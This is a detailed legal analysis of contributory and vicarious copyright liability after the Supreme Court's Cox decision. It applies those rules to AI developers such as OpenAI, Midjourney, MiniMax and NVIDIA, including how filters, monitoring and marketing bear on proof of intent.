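Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegally shared songs to particular internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of apparent infringement.

Cox said it responded to infringement notices in stages. It warned the subscriber after the second notice. After more notices, it suspended access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and heard another warning. A subscriber with 13 notices faced termination. During the period, Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but disconnected hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies also cited employees who wanted to protect revenue rather than act on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had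 ended 98% of the infringement identified.

Both sides' figures could be accurate. If warnings worked on nearly everyone, few subscribers would have reached 13 notices. But a company that wanted to keep its paying customers would also have terminated very few. The U.S. Supreme Court described the disagreement but did not resolve it, because the answer made no difference under the rule it adopted.

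The jury awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or just under $100,000 each. The appeals court upheld the finding of contributory liability because Cox had kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing. All nine justices voted to reverse, seven of them in an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas.

Thomas began with the Copyright Act, which does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. He wrote that Congress usually says so when it wants secondary liability, and that the Court was reluctant to go beyond the two forms it had already recognized, inducing infringement and tailoring a service to it. Both have counterparts in the patent statute. The Court had also said repeatedly that knowledge of infringement was insufficient for liability, beginning with a 1911 case about an unlicensed film of the novel *Ben-Hur*. The appeals court had relied on knowledge plus a failure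 to do enough about it, so its ruling could not stand.

Ochoa finds this reasoning thin. Thomas did not discuss the decades of lower court decisions that had followed Gershwin, or explain why the two recognized forms of liability should be the only ones. Ochoa also objects that the Court treated a service like a product, although a service provider may learn which customers infringe and can then stop serving them. Judge Stein had already drawn this distinction for chatbots.

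A practical argument supports the Court's result, at least for internet providers. People in a household or dormitory often share one connection, so terminating it can punish many people for what one of them did. This argument is weaker for a chatbot, because many accounts have a single user and the provider can refuse one request without closing the account. But the Court stated its rule for service providers generally and did not make liability depend on how precisely a provider could have responded.

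Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the rule. She gave the example of a customer who tells a provider that a competitor cut off his service after years of piracy. The provider can now sell him a connection without risking liability. Congress wrote the copyright safe harbor to reward providers that took reasonable steps, and Cox's lawyer conceded that the safe harbor would no longer have any effect. Sotomayor added that Cox was now free to abandon its policy of responding to notices.

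Justice Sotomayor would have decided the case on aiding-and-abetting principles, and Cox would still have won because it could not tell which person on a connection had infringed. A chatbot provider whose monitoring ties a named account to a copied output would have trouble making that defense. The provider's knowledge could have helped a plaintiff prove intent under Sotomayor's approach, but it cannot establish contributory liability by itself under the majority's rule.

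### The AI cases after Cox

OpenAI asked for judgment in June 2026, arguing that Cox had eliminated the newspapers' theory. Later that month, The New York Times agreed in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) to drop its claim about infringement by users. It asked to pursue Microsoft instead, on the theory that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe during training and had supplied it with services tailored to infringement.

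Stein refused on August 6. According to a later brief by Microsoft (2026), he reasoned that both theories had been available before Cox and that adding them would mean reopening discovery into Microsoft's intent. The Times had argued that it already had all the evidence it needed. Stein also dismissed the claims about users with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases, published the text of the rulings in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. Stein dismissed the active claim by Mashable's publisher with prejudice too. He dismissed the publisher's claims about newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, so it could try again if it had evidence of intent.

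The Times and the Daily News group then withdrew their remaining contributory claims against Microsoft, but a group of authors refused. The authors argue that Microsoft tailored the supercomputer it built for OpenAI to infringement. Microsoft replied in September that it had tailored the machine to training language models, which can be done with licensed or public-domain text.

The newspapers' claims about users ended because the law had changed. No court decided whether ChatGPT's users had infringed the newspapers' copyrights or how much OpenAI knew.

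### Can Grecco v. Twitter be squared with Cox?

One claim based on ignored warnings did survive, in *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, decided on March 31, 2026, six days after *Cox*. A photographer's company alleged that Twitter, now called X, had done nothing about more than 100 notices of infringing copies of its images. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a federal court in California distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly ignored notices of specific infringing works. The court allowed the contributory claim to continue along with the other copyright claims.

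The Supreme Court's opinion somewhat supports this distinction. If Cox's warnings and terminations counted in its favor, making no effort might count against another company. Twitter was also hosting the images and could have removed them, whereas Cox had nothing to take down because its subscribers had already shared the songs by the time a notice arrived.

But the contributory claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. The Court said that contributory liability cannot rest only on knowledge of infringement and "insufficient action to prevent it", and doing nothing is the most extreme form of insufficient action. The Court also held that intent can be shown only through inducement or tailoring, and inducement requires specific acts of encouragement. Cox's warnings helped show that it had not encouraged infringement, but the absence of warnings would not prove that a company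 had encouraged it.

Frankfurt Kurnit reads Grecco as provisionally establishing that Cox does not protect defendants who are willfully blind to specific infringement. But willful blindness only substitutes for knowledge, so where knowledge is not enough for liability, willful blindness should not be either.

The claim would be easier to defend if the photographer could show, for example, that Twitter promoted the infringing images or told users that it ignored complaints. Without such evidence, a higher court following Cox would probably reject the claim. On April 6 the Supreme Court showed how it expects lower courts to respond to Cox when it set aside a ruling against another internet provider, Grande. The appeals court had applied the simple-measures test, and the Supreme Court told it to reconsider.

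Until a higher court settles the point, an AI developer still has a reason to answer notices. A music publisher that has sent 100 unanswered complaints about the same lyrics could cite Grecco, at least to survive a motion to dismiss. The developer might not need to do much about such complaints, since Cox's efforts included only 32 terminations in two years.

### Where knowledge still matters

Contributory liability in trademark law still depends on knowledge. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), drug makers sold generic capsules that looked like a brand-name medicine, and some pharmacists put the brand's name on the bottles. The Supreme Court said a manufacturer is responsible if it intentionally induces infringement, or if it keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing.

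The Second Circuit applied this rule to an online marketplace in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010). Tiffany showed that eBay knew many of the Tiffany items on its site were counterfeit. The court ruled for eBay because liability required knowledge of particular listings, and eBay had removed the ones Tiffany reported. The court also warned that a service cannot deliberately avoid learning about particular infringing sales. eBay had looked for counterfeits and acted on what it learned, and by then it was spending as much as $20 million a year on tools to make its site safer.

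Suppose a user asks a hosted model for labels with a watchmaker's logo and puts them on counterfeit watches. Under Tiffany, the developer should not be liable merely because it knows that some users make counterfeits. The watchmaker has a much stronger claim if it identifies the account to the developer and the developer keeps producing labels for that account. A report from the developer's own monitoring system could have the same effect as notice from the watchmaker.

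Ochoa predicts that trademark defendants will ask courts to extend Cox to their cases, but the reasoning in Cox helps them less than the result does. Thomas declined to go beyond the Court's own precedents, and its trademark precedent, Inwood, accepts knowledge as a basis for liability. A lower court that replaced the Inwood rule would be departing from Supreme Court precedent.

Knowledge also matters under a part of copyright law that Cox did not change. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids anyone from intentionally removing information such as an author's name or a copyright notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that this will help or hide infringement. This is direct liability, but the developer's knowledge of what users do can help prove it. In December 2025 Stein let such a claim against OpenAI proceed, partly because the publisher had alleged that OpenAI knew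 or should have known that the removal could facilitate infringement by users. Congress wrote this knowledge requirement into the statute, so the argument that persuaded the Court in Cox doesn't apply.

When the misuse is fraud, hacking or violence rather than copyright infringement, a developer's knowledge of it can still help support a negligence claim, or an aiding-and-abetting claim under *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) and the cases that followed it.

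### The reward for acting on what monitoring finds

The fraud example can roughly illustrate how Cox changed the incentives in copyright. Suppose the 1,000 frauds were instead 1,000 infringements by users, with the same costs and detection rates.

| Rule | Effect of monitoring on the developer's yearly costs | Saving from stopping one more detected infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive knowledge (Second Circuit before Cox) | Saves $18m | $50,000 |
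| Actual knowledge (Ninth Circuit before Cox) | Adds $2m to $12m | $50,000 |
| Intent (Cox) | Adds $2m | $0 |

The Ninth Circuit figure is a range because it depends on whether simple measures could have stopped the 200 infringements that the developer detected but did not stop. If so, the developer would pay $10 million in damages plus $2 million for monitoring. If not, it would pay only for the monitoring.

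In New York, Cox therefore removed an $18 million reason to monitor, while in California it removed a penalty of up to $10 million for knowing about misuse. A developer that monitors for other reasons, such as detecting fraud or attempts to build weapons, now faces less legal risk if the same system also records copied lyrics. The publishers' argument about Anthropic's guardrails would no longer establish contributory liability by itself, though monitoring records could still help plaintiffs with other claims.

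The law now gives developers slightly more reason to build filters. A filter's records may show that a developer knew of infringement, but that knowledge alone no longer makes the developer contributorily liable, and the filter itself is evidence that the developer discouraged infringement. Developers also have less reason to avoid studying a filter's failures. But the law gives them little reason to make the filter work well, because contributory liability no longer depends on how much infringement gets through.

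In both circuits, contributory copyright liability now gives a developer almost no incentive to act on infringement that its monitoring finds. Under either of the earlier knowledge rules, a developer that detected an infringement could save $50,000 by stopping it. Under Cox, it saves nothing in damages, provided that it has not encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. It may still close the infringing user's account because of a contract with a publisher, pressure from customers or the risk of another kind of claim.

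## Can weak safeguards or marketing prove that a developer intended misuse?

After *Cox*, copyright owners can still prove intent in two ways, tailoring and inducement, which come from the Supreme Court's decisions in *Sony* (1984) and *Grokster* (2005). A missing filter does not prove intent under either test, but it can strengthen the case against a company whose marketing already suggests intent.

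### Tailoring and the video recorder

Sony's Betamax recorder, introduced in 1975, let people copy television programs at home. Disney and Universal sued Sony for contributory infringement. The trial court found that people mainly used the recorder for "time-shifting", which meant taping a program they would otherwise miss and watching it once later. Disney and Universal are now suing the image generator Midjourney, and Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* calls such generators the modern-day Betamax.

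The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios*, Justice John Paul Stevens (1984) borrowed a rule from patent law that the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not liable just because some buyers use it to infringe. Without that rule, a copyright owner could control the sale of goods that many people buy for unrelated purposes. The rule therefore protects the seller of a product that is capable of substantial lawful uses. Sony's Betamax qualified because some copyright owners, including professional sports leagues, did not object to home taping, and because the Court considered time-shifting a fair use (lawful copying without permission) even when the owner objected.

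Sony did not have to add any safeguard to get this protection. The four dissenters suggested that Sony might be able to build a recorder that let broadcasters block the taping of particular programs, but the majority did not require it to try.

### Which part of the product counts?

A general-purpose model nearly always has substantial lawful uses, so some plaintiffs have based their claims on smaller parts of AI products. The novelist Abdi Nazemian and two other authors sued the chipmaker NVIDIA over its NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit that companies use to build and train language models. They alleged that NVIDIA supplied scripts (small automated programs) that downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. The Pile included unauthorized copies of about 196,640 books.

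NVIDIA (2026) argued in a brief that the *Cox* decision protected it because a general-purpose development platform cannot be tailored to infringement. It said the authors suing it were complaining only that it had known what customers might do and had failed to stop them. Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim in May 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he agreed with the authors that the claim should be judged on the scripts rather than the whole toolkit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit* quotes his reasoning that the scripts allegedly had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement". That would distinguish them from Sony's recorder and Cox's internet service, which had other purposes.

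Frankfurt Kurnit stresses that the ruling covers what the authors alleged, not what they have proved. NVIDIA may still show that the scripts had a lawful use. The books are only part of The Pile, which holds more than 800 gigabytes of text, so a customer might have wanted the rest. NVIDIA has said it trained one of its own models on other parts of the dataset. But if the scripts fetched the whole dataset, anyone who ran them copied the books too, whatever they later used for training.

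The same reasoning could apply to features of a hosted AI product. An image generator has many lawful uses, but a preset that turns any photo into a scene from one particular film has few. A developer can avoid this risk by leaving out the preset, but adding a filter to the general model would not reduce it.

An earlier case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, raised the possibility that a whole model was built for infringement. Artists sued the company behind Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, relying partly on its chief executive's statement that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024 the judge let their claim of induced infringement proceed, leaving the facts for a later stage, as IPWatchdog reported in *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). The case was still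 in discovery two years later, according to *AI Litigation Tracker*, by Avery Williams of the law firm McKool Smith. After *Cox*, the executive's statement may not be enough, because it describes what the model can do without inviting anyone to do it.

### What counted as inducement in Grokster

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files from each other's computers. An expert for the copyright owners found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The programs also had lawful uses, such as sharing public-domain books, so the lower courts applied the Sony rule and ruled for the companies. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), Justice David Souter wrote for the Court that the Sony rule does not protect a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe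 copyright".

Much of the evidence concerned efforts by Grokster and StreamCast to attract users of Napster, an earlier music-sharing service that was losing its own copyright case. StreamCast prepared advertisements aimed at those users. Souter counted the advertisements against the company because they showed its intent, and he did not decide whether anyone outside the company had seen them. StreamCast's executives also tracked how many songs by well-known artists were on its network and hoped to offer more than its rivals.

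Neither StreamCast nor Grokster tried to build a filter. StreamCast rejected another firm's offer to help it monitor infringement, and it blocked outsiders it suspected of monitoring the network. Grokster emailed warnings to some users after copyright owners complained, but it never blocked anyone's access.

The companies made their money from advertisements in their programs. They earned more when people used the programs more, and most of that use was infringing.

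Souter wrote that the advertising revenue alone would not justify an inference of intent. Many lawful businesses earn more when customers use their products more. Under footnote 12 of the opinion, a court also cannot hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent. Otherwise, Sony could have lost for selling a recorder without a blocking device. But the missing filters strengthened the case once the Napster evidence pointed to an unlawful purpose.

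### Advertising with other people's characters

The clearest AI example so far is a suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against two companies that operate as MiniMax. Their product, Hailuo AI, makes images and short videos from text prompts, and they market it as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". A lawful product could use the same slogan, but the studios also alleged that MiniMax advertised on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with AI-generated pictures of their superheroes, and that it paid Instagram users to do the same. The studios sent a letter demanding that MiniMax stop, but the service continued.

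One of the companies argued that it had neither tailored Hailuo to infringement nor encouraged anyone to infringe, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). Judge Stanley Blumenfeld let the direct and secondary claims proceed in May 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) attributes the ruling on contributory liability to the targeted advertising, which the judge accepted as an affirmative step to induce infringement. Williams had made the same point months earlier in Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), saying that people can make Spider-Man on other platforms but that those platforms do not advertise it.

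Promoting an ordinary feature does not necessarily show that a developer intended misuse. The publishers of 243 songs, many of them recorded by Eminem, sued Meta over tools that let people add music to their posts. A court dismissed the contributory infringement claim in 2026, partly because the publishers had not identified any infringement by users. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that the court also distinguished encouraging people to use features with substantial lawful uses from encouraging them to infringe. An AI company should therefore be able to advertise that its model draws superheroes, though showing Spider-Man in the advertisement is much riskier.

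A company can also induce infringement without advertising. NVIDIA argued that the authors had to allege some promotion of infringing uses, but Tigar held that advertising is only one example of an inducing act and that writing and distributing the scripts could be another. Under this reading, the two routes to intent overlap, because supplying a tool built for infringement would satisfy both. An appeals court might distinguish them more sharply.

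MiniMax has responded with an unusual counterclaim. It says the studios accepted Hailuo's terms of use when they tested the service before suing, and that those terms require them to cover its losses. The studios deny that any contract exists. If the argument succeeded, testing a model's safeguards would be legally risky for outsiders.

### Midjourney's attempt to end the contributory claim

Midjourney's case is closer than MiniMax's because the two sides disagree about whether Midjourney encouraged infringement. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. They mainly claim that Midjourney infringes directly, but they also plead secondary liability in case the court decides that subscribers make the images.

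In July 2026, Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim without a trial. Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted in *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* that Midjourney was following the strategy that had worked for OpenAI. Midjourney argues that there is no evidence it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

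The studios replied in August that Midjourney had ignored their theory of vicarious liability, which they plead as part of the same claim. They also said their complaints were "replete with allegations" of intent, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney answered that the studios were relying partly on what other people had done, and that none of it amounted to the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement the law requires, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

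Kronstadt must take the studios' factual allegations as true, as on a motion to dismiss. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) alleges that Midjourney uses their characters to market its service. If the studios have cited specific advertisements, the MiniMax ruling suggests they should survive the motion, although Kronstadt does not have to follow another trial judge. If they have shown only that subscribers post pictures of Darth Vader, Midjourney has the better argument.

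### Does blocking violence show a choice not to block characters?

Midjourney blocks some violent and nude images, but subscribers can generate Darth Vader and Shrek. The studios suing Midjourney say the existing blocks prove that it could also block their characters and chose not to. It could reject prompts that ask for a character or screen the finished images, and the studios say other image generators already do so. They asked Midjourney to adopt such measures before they sued. According to the complaint, Midjourney's revenue for the previous year was $300 million, so cost would be a weak excuse for not adopting the measures.

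The studios found a better example after suing. Midjourney launched a video feature and blocked it from animating some images of their characters. It dropped the block after about two months, according to the studios' part of Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that both sides filed. They say Midjourney has never tried to block the characters in still images.

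Midjourney responds that users choose what to make, and that the vast majority of the more than one billion images they have made have nothing to do with the studios. It says that many pictures of famous characters are lawful commentary or non-commercial fan art, and that the studios' own employees and contractors may have made some of them. The studios never sent the notices identifying particular images that Midjourney's takedown procedure calls for. Midjourney's terms of service forbid infringement, and the company says it cannot tell lawful character images from unlawful ones, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its Next Steps* (2025).

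That last point is partly right. A filter can detect nudity in an image, but whether a picture of Shrek infringes depends on who made it and why. Software can easily recognize Shrek, so Midjourney could block every picture of him, but that would also block lawful fan art and commentary. The missing filter might therefore mean that Midjourney wants to keep customers who infringe, or that it does not want to refuse lawful requests. Yelena Ambartsumian, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Law, said the company does not want such controls because users like recognizable characters, which fits either explanation.

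A missing filter can be weak evidence of intent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 image companies want their users to infringe, and that 95 of those 100 have no character filter. Suppose that 720 of the other 900 also have none, because filters cost money and block lawful images. Of the 815 companies without a filter, 95 want infringement, or about 12%. That is only slightly higher than the 10% among all the companies, which is a good argument for footnote 12 of Grokster.

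A missing filter is stronger evidence if filters are common. If only 180 of the 900 innocent companies lacked one, 95 of the 275 companies without a filter, or 35%, would want infringement. So it matters whether the studios are right that competitors filter characters. Removing a working filter could be similarly strong evidence. If 20 of the 100 companies that want infringement had removed one, and 36 of the 900 others had too, then 36% of the companies that removed a filter would want infringement. A court would still need to know why Midjourney removed its block. The block may have caught too many lawful videos or annoyed paying customers, and internal messages could show which.

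### Does this punish companies for having filters?

Under the studios' argument, a company that blocks nudity could not say that it did not know how to build a filter, while a company with no filters still could. I doubt this would persuade many developers to drop their nudity filters, because they have other reasons to keep them, and having no filters did not help Grokster.

The risk is greater for a company deciding whether to try a character filter. If the filter works badly and the company withdraws it, the withdrawal becomes evidence, so a cautious lawyer might advise against the trial.

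American evidence law addresses a similar problem in Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A plaintiff generally cannot use a safety measure that the defendant adopted after an injury to prove fault, but can use it to show that the measure was feasible if the defendant disputes that. Applied to Midjourney, the rule might let the studios cite the video block to rebut a claim that blocking was impossible, but not to prove fault over earlier images. It probably would not cover the decision to remove the block, because removing it made infringement more likely.

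Courts also need a way to find out how weak a filter is, because one that fails once in 10,000 attempts is much better evidence of good faith than one that fails half the time. Midjourney asked for every prompt that the studios' representatives had tried while preparing their complaints, including those that produced nothing useful. In June 2026 the court refused to order the studios to hand over the unused prompts because it considered them the lawyers' confidential preparation for the case. It noted that the dispute involves tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works, so the lawyers' own attempts hardly mattered.

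Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get an infringing image. Tushnet is writing about fair use, but the same problem applies to intent. As one solution, Tushnet suggests making the plaintiff prove that the guardrails failed, once the developer has shown that it tried to prevent infringement. The court also left Midjourney free to search its own records for the studios' prompts. A developer that keeps good logs can therefore measure how often its filter fails. This gives it a reason to monitor that it would not have under a rule based on knowledge.

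Filters now pose less risk to developers as evidence of knowledge. The music publishers who had cited Anthropic's guardrails as such evidence dropped their secondary liability claims in 2026. They did not say why, but McKool Smith thinks Cox is the likely reason.

### Unrestricted products and models without safeguards

Some sellers advertise that their models lack safeguards. A model sold as "uncensored" still has lawful uses, such as writing violent fiction or testing a company's security, so the label would rarely prove that the model was tailored to misuse. The label is also weak evidence of inducement, because it does not encourage any particular wrong. The Eight Mile ruling supports the seller here.

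The seller's position gets worse as its advertising becomes more specific. If it tells customers that its model will draw the characters other companies refuse to draw, or aims advertisements at people those companies have banned for infringement, its conduct would closely resemble the pursuit of Napster's users in Grokster. The missing filter would then support the plaintiff's case, as it did there. Advertising phishing emails that get past a bank's security would likewise help prove the intent that aiding and abetting requires.

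When someone fine-tunes an open-weight model (trains it further on new data) to remove its refusals, the original developer's safeguards are still evidence that it did not want the misuse. That evidence would be weaker if the developer had also published a script for removing the safeguards. A court could examine the script separately, as Tigar examined NVIDIA's.

The purpose of a modified model matters to the liability of the person who modified it. A version with all refusals removed can still do most of what the original did. A small add-on trained only to draw one studio's character has far fewer uses, and a court that followed Nazemian could judge it separately from the model it attaches to. Its maker could still argue that people use it for parody and other fair uses, so a finding that it was tailored to infringement would not be certain.

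### When is a filter worth paying for?

The value of a filter under an intent test depends on what else the company has done. For the developer with 1,000 infringements a year at $50,000 each, a $2 million filter might stop 400 of them. If the developer has advertised with famous characters, it might face a 40% chance of liability without the filter and 25% with it. The filter would then reduce its expected cost from $20 million to $9.5 million, including the price of the filter. If it has advertised carefully, the chances might be 2% and 1%, and the filter would raise its expected cost from $1 million to $2.3 million.

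These probabilities are guesses, but similar numbers should produce the same pattern. The first developer could also reduce its expected cost to $1 million by dropping the advertisements and building no filter. That is its cheapest option unless the advertisements earn it more than $8.5 million a year. Victims would still lose up to $50 million, minus any losses from infringement that the advertisements had encouraged. So the inducement rule gives developers a much stronger reason to control their marketing than to control their models.

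The rule's effect on monitoring depends on what the company does with the results. StreamCast's executives counted popular songs because they wanted more of them, and the count became evidence against the company. An AI developer that measured requests for Spider-Man and passed the figures to its advertising team would create the same kind of record. Using the figures to improve a filter or warn repeat infringers would instead help show that the developer wanted less infringement. But if nothing else suggested bad intent, it would have little legal reason to collect them.

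## Does the power to supervise users make a developer answer for them?

Vicarious liability for copyright infringement requires only the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial benefit from the infringement, not knowledge or intent. The *Cox* decision of March 2026 narrowed only contributory liability, so a copyright owner who cannot prove that a developer intended infringement may still have a vicarious claim.

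### Dance halls, department stores and a flea market

Courts built the rule on an employer's responsibility for its workers, then applied it to businesses that did not employ the people involved. Some early cases concerned dance hall owners who hired bands that played copyrighted songs without permission. *Dreamland Ball Room, Inc. v. Shapiro, Bernstein & Co* (Evans, 1929) dealt with three such suits. The trial court had awarded the music publisher $250 in damages in each. The appeals court held the owners responsible even if the band was an independent contractor, because the band played for the hall's profit.

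The leading modern case, *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H. L. Green*, involved bootleg records. Green had licensed another company, Jalen, to run the record departments in 23 of its stores. Croft (1964) explained in *Copyrights-Liability of Store Owner for Sale of Infringing Phonograph Records by Concessionaire* that the trial court held Jalen liable but dismissed the claim against Green, and the appeals court reversed the dismissal. Jalen ordered the records and its staff sold them. But according to Croft, Green could fire those staff for misconduct, and it collected the money and deducted its fee before paying Jalen. Green also earned a percentage of every record sold, bootleg or legitimate.

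The court in Green compared dance hall owners with landlords. A landlord who charges a fixed rent and does not supervise the tenant isn't liable for what the tenant copies. A dance hall owner can be liable for what the band plays, because the owner controls the premises and makes more money when the band plays popular songs.

*Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996) loosened the required link between infringement and profit. CALI's *Indirect Infringement*, a chapter in a copyright casebook, explains that the copyright owner sued the operator of a flea market where vendors were selling counterfeits of its recordings. The operator took no commission on sales, but it collected admission, parking and concession money from people who came for cheap counterfeits. The court held that this was enough if the recordings were a "draw" for customers. The operator also patrolled the market and could remove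 any vendor for any reason.

### Napster's power to close accounts

Napster ran a central index of songs that its users offered to each other. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit held that the record companies would probably win on vicarious liability, partly because Napster's future revenue depended on attracting more users, and more music attracted them. The court also held that the *Sony* defense for products with substantial lawful uses does not apply to vicarious claims, so a general-purpose model's many lawful uses would not defeat such a claim.

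Napster's website reserved the right to close any account, with or without cause. The appeals court treated this power as evidence of control, and said that "the reserved right to police must be exercised to its fullest extent" to avoid liability. The trial judge had gone further, calling Napster's description of its improved methods of blocking users "tantamount to an admission" that it could police the service.

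The Ninth Circuit agreed only in part, because Napster's power to police was limited by how its system worked at the time. Its software checked that a file was in the MP3 format but did not examine the music. Napster could, however, search the file names in its index, just as its users and the record companies could. Users sometimes misspelled song names, but the names had to be roughly right for others to find the files, so Napster had to police the index.

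It is unclear how this limit would apply to a chatbot. The model processes every prompt, so the provider has access to far more than Napster did. But a model can process a request for song lyrics without detecting that the answer infringes someone's copyright. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Google could not police other websites, partly because its software could not compare every image online with every copyrighted image. If courts consider only the tools a system already has, a developer that builds a detector for copied lyrics increases what it must police. A developer that never builds one could argue that its system cannot detect infringement, although that excuse gets weaker as detectors become cheap and common.

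### Indirect pressure is not enough control

Later in 2007, the Ninth Circuit set a clearer limit in *Perfect 10 v. Visa*. Websites were selling stolen copies of Perfect 10's photographs, and Visa and other card companies kept processing the payments after Perfect 10 complained. The court ruled 2–1 for the card companies. It reasoned that they could make infringement less profitable by refusing payments, but could not remove a photograph or stop a website from copying it. The dissenting judge thought this distinction was unrealistic because a website that sells pictures needs to be paid.

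The majority's rule separates companies that can stop an infringing act from those that can only make it more expensive. A developer that runs the model can usually stop the act by refusing to produce the copy. A cloud company that rents computers to the developer looks more like Visa if its only power is to end the contract.

### What counts as profit from infringement?

The record companies' vicarious claim against Cox failed because of the benefit requirement. In the Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), they relied on three main pieces of evidence:

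- About 13% of Cox's traffic was file-sharing between users, and over 99% of that was infringing.
- Subscribers with 20 or more infringement notices paid more each month, on average, than those with one or two.
- Cox considered a subscriber's payments when deciding whether to disconnect them. One message proposed giving a repeat infringer another chance and noted that the customer paid $317.63 a month.

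The court found all of this insufficient. Cox would have collected the same monthly fees even if every subscriber had stopped infringing. People who paid for faster service might have been streaming movies lawfully or living in large households, and nobody had shown that customers chose Cox for its leniency. The message about the $317.63 showed that Cox profited from selling internet access, which is different from profiting from infringement. The court therefore did not consider whether Cox could supervise its subscribers.

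Flat fees can still count as a direct benefit when a service is valuable because of infringing material. The Fourth Circuit contrasted Napster with America Online, which had escaped liability in *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004) for infringement on an online forum. There was no evidence that customers had joined America Online for the infringing material or had left when it became unavailable.

In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2025), the Department of Justice advised the Supreme Court not to review the ruling. It argued that a landlord who keeps an infringing tenant for the rent does not thereby gain an interest in the infringement. It added that Cox's subscribers were customers, whereas vicarious liability usually concerns employees or others acting for the defendant. A dance hall might be liable for the band it hires but not for customers who record the show on their phones.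 A chatbot is hard to place in this comparison because the user requests the song but the provider's model generates it.

The Supreme Court declined in 2025 to hear the record companies' appeal on this point, as its decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) notes. That refusal leaves the Fourth Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it, and courts outside that circuit do not have to follow the ruling. But the Department of Justice found no disagreement among the appeals courts about the need for a financial benefit from the infringement itself.

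### The first AI rulings

Judges have so far considered vicarious claims against AI companies mainly at the pleading stage. Loeb & Loeb reported that the music publishers' vicarious claim against Anthropic initially failed in March 2025 for the same reason as their contributory claim.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the amended claim proceed that October. Anthropic's motion did not dispute that it could supervise users, only that it had a direct financial interest in their infringement. The court accepted two of the publishers' allegations of financial benefit. The first was that Anthropic was paid each time someone requested the publishers' lyrics through its API (the connection that lets other companies' software use Claude), and again when Claude produced them. The second was that the lyrics drew customers, because Claude would be less popular without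 its training text, which included the lyrics.

The first allegation is stronger because a fee for each request resembles Green's percentage of each record sale. In the second, the publishers combine the benefit of training on lyrics with the benefit of users requesting them, but Anthropic could gain from the training even if no user ever asked for lyrics. The publishers also said that countless users had asked for their lyrics, but under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, extensive infringement does not show why customers signed up. The publishers later dropped their secondary claims, so no court tested these allegations against evidence.

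Judge Tigar took a stricter view in the authors' suit against NVIDIA in May 2026. He allowed the contributory claim over NVIDIA's download scripts to continue but dismissed the vicarious claim. According to Loeb & Loeb, he found that the authors had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it had the legal right or practical ability to stop customers from using the books. He also found that they had not shown that access to the books drew customers. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reported that the dismissal was without prejudice, so the authors can try again.

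Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) reports that the court accepted an allegation that Meta had the power to "stop or limit" infringement. The claim, which was over Eminem's songs, failed only because the publishers had not connected Meta's advertising and subscription revenue to those particular songs. Meta was not sued over AI in that case, but a chatbot's revenue raises the same problem. If courts apply this requirement consistently, the owner of a few songs will struggle to show that a service with millions of uses profits from those songs.

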